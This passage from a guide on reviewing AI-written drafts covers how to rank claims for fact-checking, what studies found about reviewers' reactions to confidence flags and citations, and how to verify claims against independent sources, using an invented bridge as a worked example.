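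A model may also fail to give a claim a usable rating. A reviewer shouldn't treat a missing rating as a pass, because it gives no information about the claim. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes the correction of two collections of English sentences paired with logical formulas. People first review the items for which the model's output was unreadable, then those it was unsure about, and finally those it approved, if they have time. Accuracy rose fastest in the early stages.

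### How fact-checkers judge harm

Professional fact-checkers have long had to choose among far more claims than they can check. Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 of them from 15 countries. All 23 gave priority to claims that could cause physical harm, such as bad medical advice or a rumour that might provoke an attack. They also considered how badly a claim could hurt anyone who acted on it and how many people it would reach, since small harms to many people add up. If a claim would take too long to check, they usually dealt with easier ones first.

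In effect, the fact-checkers were weighing the harm a claim could do against the effort of checking it, but few had a systematic way to do this. Most decided case by case, often in discussion with colleagues. Sehat and colleagues therefore wrote a questionnaire that covers how far a claim could divide a society, prompt people to act, seem believable, spread, and exploit vulnerable groups.

A reviewer working on one report can simplify this. All its claims reach roughly the same readers, so spread matters mainly for the title, the summary and any chart that people are likely to copy. It is more useful to consider what a reader might do because of a claim. An error in an instruction to take, pay or sign something can do harm even if only twenty people read the report.

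Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, offers a more formal method, based on a study of 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading. He asks three questions in order:

1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantively false understanding? A report that names the wrong type of plane in a crash may still give a true picture of what happened. A report that names the wrong winner of an election does not.
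2. Would enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? One believer is enough for an armed attack, but a damaging boycott needs thousands.
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it?

The second question has an exception that matters for reports. Some false numbers do damage whether or not anybody believes them, because they are used as given in an official procedure. A wrong figure that somebody will copy into a budget or an application therefore deserves a high score, even if it looks dull.

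Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have used the method in trials since 2024. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to keep judgements consistent between people, and he still wants independent researchers to compare its predictions with what actually happens. For a single reviewer, a rough scale is enough:

| h | What an error would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leave the reader's understanding unchanged |
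| 2 | Mislead the reader on a minor point |
| 3 | Change an argument or conclusion |
| 4 | Lead somebody to make a bad decision |
| 5 | Injure somebody, or misrepresent what a person said or did |

The reviewer should also consider how a missed error could harm her and her employer. A lawyer who cites an invented case name can lose the right to practise, even if the error hardly affects a reader's understanding of the law.

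A model can suggest these scores, with mixed results. Researchers call this task check-worthiness detection. In *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Majer and Šnajder (2024) gave models the written guidelines that people had used to decide which claims deserved checking. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the human labels scored up to 0.927 out of 1 on American presidential debates, but only 0.583 on tweets about COVID-19. Its confidence scores also produced usable rankings. Those scores measured how sure the model was that a claim was worth checking, not how sure it was that the claim was true. A reviewer who wants both needs to ask for them separately.

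### Quick checks and deep checks

The effort a check takes depends partly on how thorough it is. In *BudgetVerify*, Jenq and Shen (2026) tested a system that chooses one of three levels of checking for each answer to a question about company accounts. At the lowest level, it accepts the answer. At the middle level, a model looks for obvious slips, such as a miscopied number or faulty arithmetic, and otherwise leaves the answer alone. At the highest level, the model solves the problem again from the source without seeing the answer, then compares the two.

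For all six models tested, choosing the level of checking separately for each answer gave better accuracy than using one level throughout at the same cost. The first additional checks brought large gains, which shrank as more were added. In some cases, varying the level matched or beat applying the strongest check to every answer, possibly because the strongest check sometimes changed correct answers.

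A human reviewer can divide her checks in the same way. If the likely error is a miscopied figure, she can compare it with the cited page in a minute. If the text gives a ratio or a growth rate, she may have to find the original numbers and calculate it herself, because a figure can match a number on the page and still describe the wrong year or use the wrong total.

A model's confidence can help decide which claims need a deeper check. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, used two signals. The first was how strongly a model favoured "true" over "false" when judging a claim. The second was how far the model's explanations contradicted each other when it explained the claim once assuming it was true and once assuming it was false. Another program measured the contradiction.

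| Signals | What the system did |
|---|---|
| Certain and consistent | Answered without searching |
| Certain but inconsistent | Searched for evidence on the points where the explanations conflicted |
| Uncertain but consistent | Identified the missing information and searched for it |
| Uncertain and inconsistent | Searched repeatedly until it had enough evidence |

The second row is the most useful for a reviewer, because it calls for a search when the model states a claim with certainty but gives conflicting explanations for it. On such claims, the narrow search did better than the long general one in all three test sets (in one, its combined accuracy score was 0.66 against 0.58). A reviewer shouldn't copy the first row, though, because the claims in it are still unverified. They belong at the bottom of her list.

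Sending uncertain claims to a stronger checker may also catch fewer unsupported claims than the overall accuracy suggests. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared two models at deciding whether documents supported 495 claims. Jev, a specialised model, was about as accurate overall as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and cost 187 times less, but it accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, against 14.1% for Astra. The researchers then kept Jev's verdict when it was confident and sent the other claims to Astra. This matched Astra's overall accuracy for about a third of the price, but still accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims.

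Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random did just as well on overall accuracy. The savings came from using the expensive model less, and Jev's confidence had no detectable benefit in a sample of this size. Anyone who sets up such a system should also test a random selection, and the comparison should include how many false claims get through as well as overall accuracy. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives a formula for the trade-off, which takes the benefit of the true claims accepted and subtracts the harm from the false claims accepted and the cost of the references consulted. If one false claim could ruin a report, paying for more references is usually better.

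### Putting the signals together

A reviewer can combine all this in four steps.

**First, take out the claims that need checking whatever the model's confidence.** These are:

- instructions that could injure somebody or cost them money, such as doses, safety limits and legal deadlines
- accusations against a person or organisation that readers could identify
- direct quotations
- the existence and details of every cited work
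- figures in the title or summary, and any claim that the main conclusion depends on
- anything that a law, court or employer requires a person to verify.

A five-point scale understates the harm of the most serious errors. If a wrong founding date counts as one unit of harm, a wrong dose may count as a thousand, so a 1% chance of a wrong dose amounts to ten units of expected harm. That is about five times what all four checks in the first example would remove. A model's ratings also aren't precise enough to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 3% one. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) takes a similar approach. A cheap model sorts the web pages and a more thorough model review follows, but a person must examine the evidence, with a medical or legal specialist where necessary, before anyone publishes a finding about a page or an insurer.

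If these claims alone would use up the checking budget, the reviewer needs more time or a shorter text.

**Second, the reviewer estimates r, the probability that a claim is wrong, for each remaining claim.** If the model states 80% confidence, r starts at 0.20. If she has tested the model on similar texts, she should instead use the error rate she found at that confidence. She should set r to at least 0.5 if the model gave no rating, a second draft gives a different detail, the citation failed, or the claim rests on another that turned out to be false. She shouldn't lower r just because the drafts agree.

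**The third step is to make rough estimates of h, c and q and sort the claims by value.** Checkers should group claims that one document can settle, because finding and understanding the document takes most of the time.

Fourth, fact-checkers should reserve some time for claims about scope, cause and conclusions, and for a random sample of unflagged claims. However, *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) warns that a partial audit doesn't prove that the whole text is reliable.

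In the Aldmoor paragraph, the first step removes the surveyor's quotation and the three claims that accuse the engineers of ignoring a warning. The reviewer has already checked Hobb's book and found that traffic rose by 45%. Six claims remain. "High" confidence counts as an r of 0.10, "medium" as 0.25 and "low" as 0.50, and the other figures are guesses.

| Claim | Stated confidence | r | h | c | Minutes | Value per minute |
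|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge revived the valley's economy | High | 0.50 | 3 | 1.0 | 2 (to cut or soften) | 0.75 |
| It opened in 1931 | High | 0.10 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| It cost £212,000 | Low | 0.50 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Edith Larne designed it | High | 0.10 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Flooding closed it in 1935 | Medium | 0.25 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.10 |
| The closure lasted eleven weeks | Low | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 |

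The claim about the economy comes first despite its high rating, because the traffic figure that supported it was wrong. The length of the closure comes last even though the model was unsure of it. If one county record gives the opening date, the cost and the designer, the reviewer can check all three in perhaps four minutes instead of six. One search may also cover both flood claims, since any report on the ignored warning will probably give the date and length of the closure.

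## How reviewers react to flags, citations and explanations

Putting claims in a good order for checking helps catch errors only if reviewers do the checks and recognise the errors. Many studies of flags and citations measure how much people trust an answer, rather than whether they check more and find more mistakes. The few experiments that measured checking and error detection had mixed results.

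### How seldom people check unprompted

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 chatbot users in the United States. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. Those who checked usually looked for more information online or read the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the two least common methods.

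Studies that observe people's behaviour find less checking. In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 20 people with no training in data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT in 60 sessions. Eight of them expressed doubts about its output, and 42 of the 178 charts were unusable or hard to use, yet participants tried to verify the data only three times. They mostly reacted when something looked wrong, which gives little protection against a false date because it looks just like a true one. Employees may be no more careful. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model output without verifying its accuracy.

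### Marking the whole answer, each step or each word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing a model's uncertainty changes this behaviour. Their 192 participants, mostly graduates and none with a medical job, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an AI answer, which was wrong for four of the eight. Before deciding, they could open the links in the answer or search the web. Each participant saw one of four versions:

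- no uncertainty information
- a single bar with the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
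| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant drop | No significant drop | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant drop | No significant drop | 64.8% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, so no version reliably helped people get more answers right.

The word-level shading made people agree with the AI more often (odds ratio 1.62, where 1 means no effect), whether the AI was right or wrong. Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and agreement with wrong ones from 51.7% to 57.3%. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. In an ordinary report, where most claims are right, the same change could raise a reviewer's average accuracy and still let more errors through. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people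 about particular parts of an answer. People may read the unshaded words as approved, although the shading partly reflects the model's choice of wording rather than its knowledge of the facts.

By contrast, people who saw the step-level diagram opened fewer links (odds ratio 0.42) and searched less (odds ratio 0.81, though the table's percentages imply a larger drop). Villavicencio and colleagues warn that such a display can replace outside checking. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised all the key information.

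The uncertainty diagram seems to have helped people choose which answers to check. People with the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions that the AI got wrong but only 15.7% of those it got right. People without any uncertainty display searched about a third of the time, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Most of the searches that the diagram prevented were therefore on right answers, which is how a flag should work. But people with the diagram still agreed with 51.9% of the wrong answers, almost exactly the same share as people without it.

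The questions may have been too hard. One participant reported checking everything carefully by web search and felt very confident, but got only half the answers right. The uncertainty scores were also uncorrected and probably overconfident. And the versions differed in more than their level of detail. The bar and the diagram used percentages the model stated, while the shading used token probabilities, and the diagram included arguments that the other versions lacked. The experiment is good evidence that the form of a flag changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that the level of detail is the reason.

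### Citations and highlights

Citations raise trust even when nobody reads them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant search results as citations, while others got citations that the researchers took at random from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a source about mortgages.

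People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Even that figure is generous, because moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking, whether or not the person opened the page.

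When people looked at random citations, the benefit disappeared. They rated those answers 7.55 on average, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking was also associated with lower trust in general. The experiment can't show whether people checked because they already had doubts or began to doubt because of what they saw.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) found that showing the passages behind an answer raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the passages. People's trust also didn't always match the quality of the answers, even when they compared a better and a worse answer to the same question.

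Highlighting has similar problems. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) coloured every phrase of an answer by a program's estimate of how factual it was. Participants preferred this to the other designs, trusted it more and said it made the answer easier to validate. These are opinions, however, and people can find an answer easy to validate but still miss its errors. Colouring every phrase also marks most of them as probably fine, which helps a casual reader but is risky for a reviewer who has to find the exceptions.

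*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), from the same research group, compared four ways of treating an answer: highlighting the less factual parts, highlighting the more factual parts, removing the less factual parts, and making them vaguer. In an online experiment, 148 people trusted the answers with removed or vaguer content more than the highlighted ones and thought them just as good. Removing doubtful content or making it vaguer could be reasonable for a public chatbot, but both are harmful for someone checking a draft, because she loses the marks that would have shown her where to look. Changing "eleven weeks" to "some time" also makes the claim harder to check without establishing whether it was true.

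Highlights can also connect parts of an answer to the facts in the question that are meant to support them. *HoT* (2025) proposes this format and acknowledges that it may fool users into accepting wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the paper tests having a second model rate each highlight. The second model gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones, which is some help. But it rated 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers as high confidence, so a reader who trusted the ratings would find most of a wrong answer well supported.

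### Explanations and error verifiability

If a bare flag gives reviewers too little information, the model can also explain its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) examine whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call error verifiability.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts everything it writes will judge 90% of its answers correctly without catching a single error. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with a balanced measure. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge who hasn't seen the explanation assesses it correctly. They then calculate how often judges are correct in each group after reading the explanation, and average the four results with equal weight.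 Someone who accepts everything scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5, the chance level.

In a small test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the gap amounts to about four judgements out of 152. This difference is too small to show that explanations do harm, but they did not help these students much. The students could already solve many of the problems themselves, and a reviewer who knows less about a subject may benefit more from an explanation.

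For the larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as judges, after finding that these models agreed moderately well with the students. Training that made models more accurate did not make their errors easier to spot. For example, when the judges saw only the answers of one small model, Tulu 3.1, to school arithmetic problems, they accepted some that were wrong. After the model was trained on example answers, its explanations led the judges to catch 71.7% of these errors. After further training on human preferences, they caught only 60.2%. The researchers suspect that the preference training made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

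They also tested hedging. They ranked answers by the model's confidence, rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure, and varied the share they rewrote. In most settings, the best results came from rewriting all of the answers or none of them, rather than only the least confident, and the improvement was usually below 0.02 on the balanced measure. Hedging everything worked at least as well as hedging only the answers the model was unsure of, probably because the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones too poorly.

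Changing the style of an explanation didn't reliably help either. The consistent gains came from adding information:

| What the rewritten explanation added | Where it helped | Gain on the balanced measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the model's other attempts at the problem | Mathematics | 0.024 to 0.083 |
| A stronger model's verdict on each factual claim | Factual questions | 0.026 to 0.086 |

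Comparing attempts did not reliably help with factual questions, presumably because a false fact is less likely than a faulty calculation to conflict with another attempt. For facts, the explanation needed information from outside the model that wrote it. These gains are modest, and they were measured with model judges, so they can't establish how much a human reviewer would benefit. But they suggest that a flag should show what conflicts with the claim, if anything does. For example, "another draft gives 1934" is more useful beside the Aldmoor Bridge's opening date than "low confidence".

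### Turning flags into a list of checks

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of the same name that marks specific doubtful details in a long answer and ranks them in a side panel. Clicking on a detail opens a card that explains what may be wrong with it and suggests how to check it. The comparison version used the same underlying scores to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

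Eighteen people used both versions to prepare a text for a teammate. They had exactly five checks for each text. For each check, they had to choose an action, such as opening a Wikipedia page, and record a verdict with a reason.

| Average per person | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on something with no error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
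| Verdicts that were correct | 72.5% | 62.5% (difference not significant) |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate, out of 5 | 3.59 | 2.75 |

With U-Lens, almost every item people checked was a real error, which is a large improvement in where they looked. But they still got more than a quarter of the verdicts wrong, and would have done better by marking every item they selected as false. Some may have recorded an error as impossible to verify, which is a more cautious mistake than accepting it. Directing people to an error evidently doesn't ensure that they recognise it.

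The study had no version without flags, so it compares only two ways of presenting them. The researchers also chose texts from a small model that contained several errors, so wasted checks were easier to avoid than they would be in a good draft.

More worryingly, one participant said in an interview, of an error in an unmarked sentence, that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. The study measured how well people used their five checks but did not count the errors that remained elsewhere in the text. A tool like this could therefore raise flag precision and save time while making unflagged errors more likely to remain.

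### When expressed uncertainty reduces over-reliance

Some warnings reduce people's over-trust in a model. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues studied how people respond when a model expresses doubt in words. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, the study found that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while an impersonal phrase about "an uncertainty" was less effective. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite Metzger and colleagues, who reduced over-trust with plain statements of a model's limitations.

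Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Those extra rejections are much less of a problem for a reviewer who uses the highlighting only to decide what to check than for someone who has to accept or reject an answer on the spot.

The results differ partly because the studies gave people different things to do. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a medicine. People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when it came with a high-confidence signal, such as a label reading "85%", and 3.62 when it came with a low-confidence one, such as "30%". Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer made a significant difference to their trust. They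 had no chance to check anything themselves, so the experiment could not show whether such signals lead to more checking. Ding and colleagues let people look at the sources but gave them no particular reason to. The medical study gave people hard questions, a search box and a decision to make, and even those who saw no uncertainty information opened links on more than half the questions. In the study by Mei and colleagues, people made five checks because they were required to.

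Flags also have to be selective, and even when they pick out errors, the reviewer still needs a source she can understand. It is easier to check where a lawyer worked on Wikipedia than to resolve a difficult medical question with a web search.

People also disagree about what a confidence rating means. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, people variously took it to mean the chance of being right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Reviewers who see the same rating could therefore differ on whether to check a claim.

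### Designing the review

These findings suggest some rules for anyone who sets up a review, whether in special software or a shared spreadsheet.

Each flag should be a task with a required outcome. A reviewer can notice a "low confidence" flag and move on. A flag such as "Find the date the bridge reopened, in a source from the time" gives her a specific task, which stays open until she records that the source confirmed the claim, contradicted it or could not be found. This arrangement may account for part of U-Lens's results, but the comparison version had it too, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

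Unflagged text should never look safe. A green background or a tick can lead the reviewer to skip a claim that nobody has examined. The label "not checked" is accurate for every claim until someone opens a source. It also helps to show the reviewer the flags only after she has read a clean copy and marked her own doubts, so that she reads the whole text at least once without the model directing her attention. This takes longer, but it is a sensible precaution given how the U-Lens participants described their reading.

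The record should state whether somebody opened the source, because a citation looks the same before and after a check. Most people in the citation experiment never even looked at the address. Warren and colleagues also mention research in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still relied on some wrong ones. Asking reviewers for a page number or the exact words makes it harder to mark a source as checked without reading it.

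A record for three of the Aldmoor claims might look like this, with invented results:

| Claim | Task | Source opened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closure lasted eleven weeks | Find the closing and reopening dates in a source from the time | Yes: county minutes, p. 14 | Contradicted: seven weeks. Corrected. |
| The surveyor called the repair "a lesson dearly bought" | Find the exact words | No: no copy of his report found | Unconfirmed. Quotation cut. |
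| Edith Larne designed the bridge | None set yet | No | Not checked |

Anyone who shows confidence ratings should state beside them what they mean, for example "the model's own estimate of the chance that this claim is right; nobody has checked it". If the model also gives an explanation, the reviewer should note what she found in the source before reading the explanation. A fluent explanation can make a wrong claim more convincing, and she can judge it more easily once she has seen the evidence.

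An organisation can test its own design by planting known errors in a few texts, some flagged and some not. Half the reviewers see the flags and half don't, and both groups get the same amount of time. The organisation then counts the errors each group corrects, separately for flagged and unflagged claims. If the group with flags corrects more of the flagged errors but misses more of the unflagged ones, the design needs changing, even if every reviewer says the flags helped.

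## Checking a claim against an independent source

Once a reviewer has chosen a claim to check, she has to compare it with something outside the text. Careful editing can't replace this comparison. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI changes people's sense of reality. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, in which editors and proofreaders challenged his citations as well as his prose. He later found that 26 quotations in the book failed verification.

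The New York Times exposed the first of them. The newspaper found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed, according to its report, which the Miami Herald carried as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. In one, the technology journalist Kara Swisher supposedly compared a language model to a mirror, "ultimately empty behind the surface". She replied by text message that she "never said that", according to FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026).

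Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and he believes that it "fixed" some quotations along the way. He and his editors caught the errors that looked wrong, such as dead links, but missed the ones that read well. An editor can judge from the text alone whether a quotation is clear, relevant and in the right place. The Swisher quotation was all of these, but an editor could learn that it was invented only by asking her.

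### What makes a source independent

A source used to check a claim must have a separate origin from the model's text and its mistakes, and it must also be able to contradict the claim.

Swisher could have confirmed the quotation as easily as she denied it, so her answer was a real test of it. A company, however, is unlikely to announce that its new battery is no better than the old one, so while its announcement is good evidence of what it claims, it is poor evidence about the battery.

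It can be hard to spot that two sources share an origin. Suppose two newspapers report that the Aldmoor Bridge cost £212,000, and both took the figure from one council press release. They count as one source for that figure, even if the articles look different. Matching phrases or the same odd detail in both articles would suggest a shared origin.

Some apparent sources are themselves machine-made. A June 2026 post on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page lists five nonexistent people whom a website called News-USA Today had recently quoted as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. A reviewer checking one of these quotations would find what looked like a news article, with the person's name, employer and exact words.

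Invented references spread in a similar way. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes a manuscript sent to a journal he edits. It cited a 2021 paper of his, "Education governance and datafication", which he had never written. Online, he found the same title with a co-author, a different year and a different journal. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, reports that the non-existent paper had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, he got a confident answer that the paper existed, with a reference to a page from another journal that had itself cited the invented paper.

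Some of the citing papers are dated before ChatGPT's release, so a person may have made the original mistake, though Tay doubts the dates are correct. The study summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models* found that models build hallucinated references from real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways, so two models could independently invent the same one.

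Several sources that seem to confirm a claim can all trace back to one origin, as a hoax showed. In early 2024, researchers in Sweden invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were soon describing it to users as real. Three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. For a while, a fact-checker could have found chatbots, preprints and a peer-reviewed article that all described the condition as real. If she had opened the preprints, she would have seen that they thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise and that at least one stated the whole paper was made up.

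A checker can test whether two sources are independent by tracing each one back to somebody who saw, measured, decided or wrote the thing. If both depend on the same source, they count as one. A source older than chatbots, such as a newspaper printed in 1935, can't have copied one, although it may have copied somebody's mistake. The AI summary at the top of search results doesn't count as a source, because a model wrote it, but the pages it links to may.

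A source can be independent even if the model learned the fact from it. For example, a model's output has no effect on what a county's account book records about payments to builders. But if the clerk wrote down the wrong sum and the model learned it from the book, comparing the two won't reveal the error. For a claim that could do serious harm, it is worth finding a second record made separately, such as the builder's own invoice.

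### Where to look for each kind of claim

Different kinds of claims need different sources, and each kind has a type of source that often seems to confirm it but doesn't.

| Claim | Source to open | What to compare | Common near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The recording, transcript or original publication, or failing that the speaker | Every word, who spoke, and the sentences around it | A paraphrase in quotation marks, or the right words from the wrong person |
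| Number | The records of whoever measured or counted | The value, unit, year and what it covers | An estimate given as the final figure |
| Date | A record from the time | The event as well as the date | The date of the announcement or completion |
| Scientific finding | The paper itself and its current page on the publisher's site | What the study measured, in whom, and how strong the result was | A correlation reported as a cause |
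| Legal authority | The full judgment or statute, from an official site or legal database | What the court decided, and whether it is still law | A real case that mentions the point without deciding it |
| Current fact | The responsible body's own page, opened that day | The date to which the fact applies | Something that was true last year |

Asking the speaker is a quick way to check a quotation, but people forget what they have said, so a recording is better evidence than a denial. When Rosenbaum replaced the invented quotation with a real one, he also confirmed the new wording with Swisher.

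Errors in numbers and dates often come from giving a real figure the wrong label. Suppose a model says a county paid £212,000 for a bridge, but the county's accounts show that this was the price in the builder's contract and that the county finally paid £238,000. Searching the accounts for "212,000" would find the number and seem to confirm the claim. Similarly, a plaque may give the year builders finished a bridge, although traffic first crossed it the following spring.

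A language model's summary of a scientific study may claim more than the study found. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. Claude told him the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had used poetry workshops to explore what two community groups thought about environmental change, and had not examined memory. In his own use, Illingworth now sees far fewer invented findings and mostly sees overclaiming, such as summaries that present a limitation the researchers admitted as if it were a key finding. He cites a 2025 comparison in which AI summaries of 100 medical articles were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries to contain broad generalisations.

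Illingworth asks the model for the exact sentence that supports each claim, together with the title, author, year and link. He warns that the model can invent the sentence too, but the reviewer can search the paper for it. He estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it about ten. A reviewer needs the longer reading to catch a missing condition or a correlation reported as a cause.

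A publisher can also retract a paper after publication. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026), Springer Nature retracted a widely cited 2025 article on ChatGPT's benefits for students because of discrepancies in its analysis. Science-Based Medicine's *Zombie Science* describes a paper retracted in 2010 that had 667 citations, about half of them made after the retraction. Publishers put a notice on the online version, but printed and saved copies don't change, so the reviewer should check the publisher's current page even if she has a saved copy.

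A legal authority needs a similar check, because a later court may have overruled a decision or the legislature may have changed a statute. Legal databases have a tool called a citator that lists later cases and how they treated a decision.

Current facts go out of date between drafting and publication, so the last check should be close to publication. The responsible body's page can establish who holds an office or what a permit costs, but it is a much weaker source on whether the body's policies worked.

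### Judging an unfamiliar site

Reviewers will often come across sites they have never heard of. They can judge these by lateral reading, which means relying on what others say about a site instead of on its own design, tone and "About" page. For example, News-USA Today describes itself as an independent publisher of "clear, accurate, and useful journalism". Anyone who stayed on the site would find little reason to doubt this description, and might even confuse the site with the newspaper *USA Today*.

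A reviewer reading laterally would open a new tab and search for the site's name with words such as "owner", "errors" or "fake". She would also look up the quoted expert on the employer's site. For News-USA Today, either search could lead her to EFF's complaint that the experts don't exist. These searches take a minute or two, and it makes sense to do them before reading the article closely, because a detailed, well-written article is persuasive even when it is false.

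Reputation is only a guide. A respected newspaper can repeat a bad figure, and a hobbyist's page may reproduce a scan of the document the reviewer needs. A small site may have drawn no criticism only because nobody has examined it. If lateral reading turns up nothing about a page, the reviewer should use it to find the original record and not count it as a source itself.

### Supported, contradicted, partly right or not found

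Each check should end in one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What to do with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Independent evidence covers every part, and no equally reliable source contradicts it | Keep it and record the page |
| Contradicted | A reliable source conflicts with it, and no equally strong evidence supports it | Correct or cut it |
| Partly right | The evidence supports one part and contradicts another | Rewrite the wrong part and check the new wording |
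| Not found | The available evidence doesn't settle it | Search elsewhere, mark it as unconfirmed, or cut it |

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gave similar definitions to the experts who checked its claims, but it had no "partly right" category, so one contradicted detail made a whole sentence contradicted. The extra category is useful to an editor because she can repair the sentence. If the deputy surveyor, not the surveyor, had called the Aldmoor repair "a lesson dearly bought", she would only need to change the job title. She should still count the claim as an error when she estimates how reliable the model is.

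A "not found" result can reflect the limits of the search as well as a problem with the claim. Tay explains that an index search can miss a real work because it exists only in print, is behind a paywall, or is cited with one wrong initial.

A failed search counts more against a claim when the search was likely to succeed if the claim was right. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are right, and a search never finds support for a wrong one. If the search finds support for 90% of the right claims, it fails for the 20 wrong claims and 8 right ones, so a claim whose search failed has a 29% chance of being right, down from 80%. If the search finds support for only 30% of the right claims, it fails for the 20 wrong claims and 56 right ones, so the chance falls only to 74%.

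A search for a recent judgment in a complete legal database is close to the 90% case, while a search for a surveyor's remark in a county's half-digitised newspapers is more like the 30% case. The record should include where the reviewer looked, because "not found in the court's own database" is a strong warning but "not found on the first page of search results" means very little.

### The full source, a few passages or an explanation

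Many tools are now meant to spare reviewers from reading the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects reviewers' judgement. They took five details, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three news articles about conservation research. A model extracted the right answers and, when asked, also wrote plausible wrong ones. The 162 participants each judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong.

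One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The last group saw a model's explanation of the answer, without the article. The researchers measured the values in the first three rows of the table, and the rest are estimates calculated from those values.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
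| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
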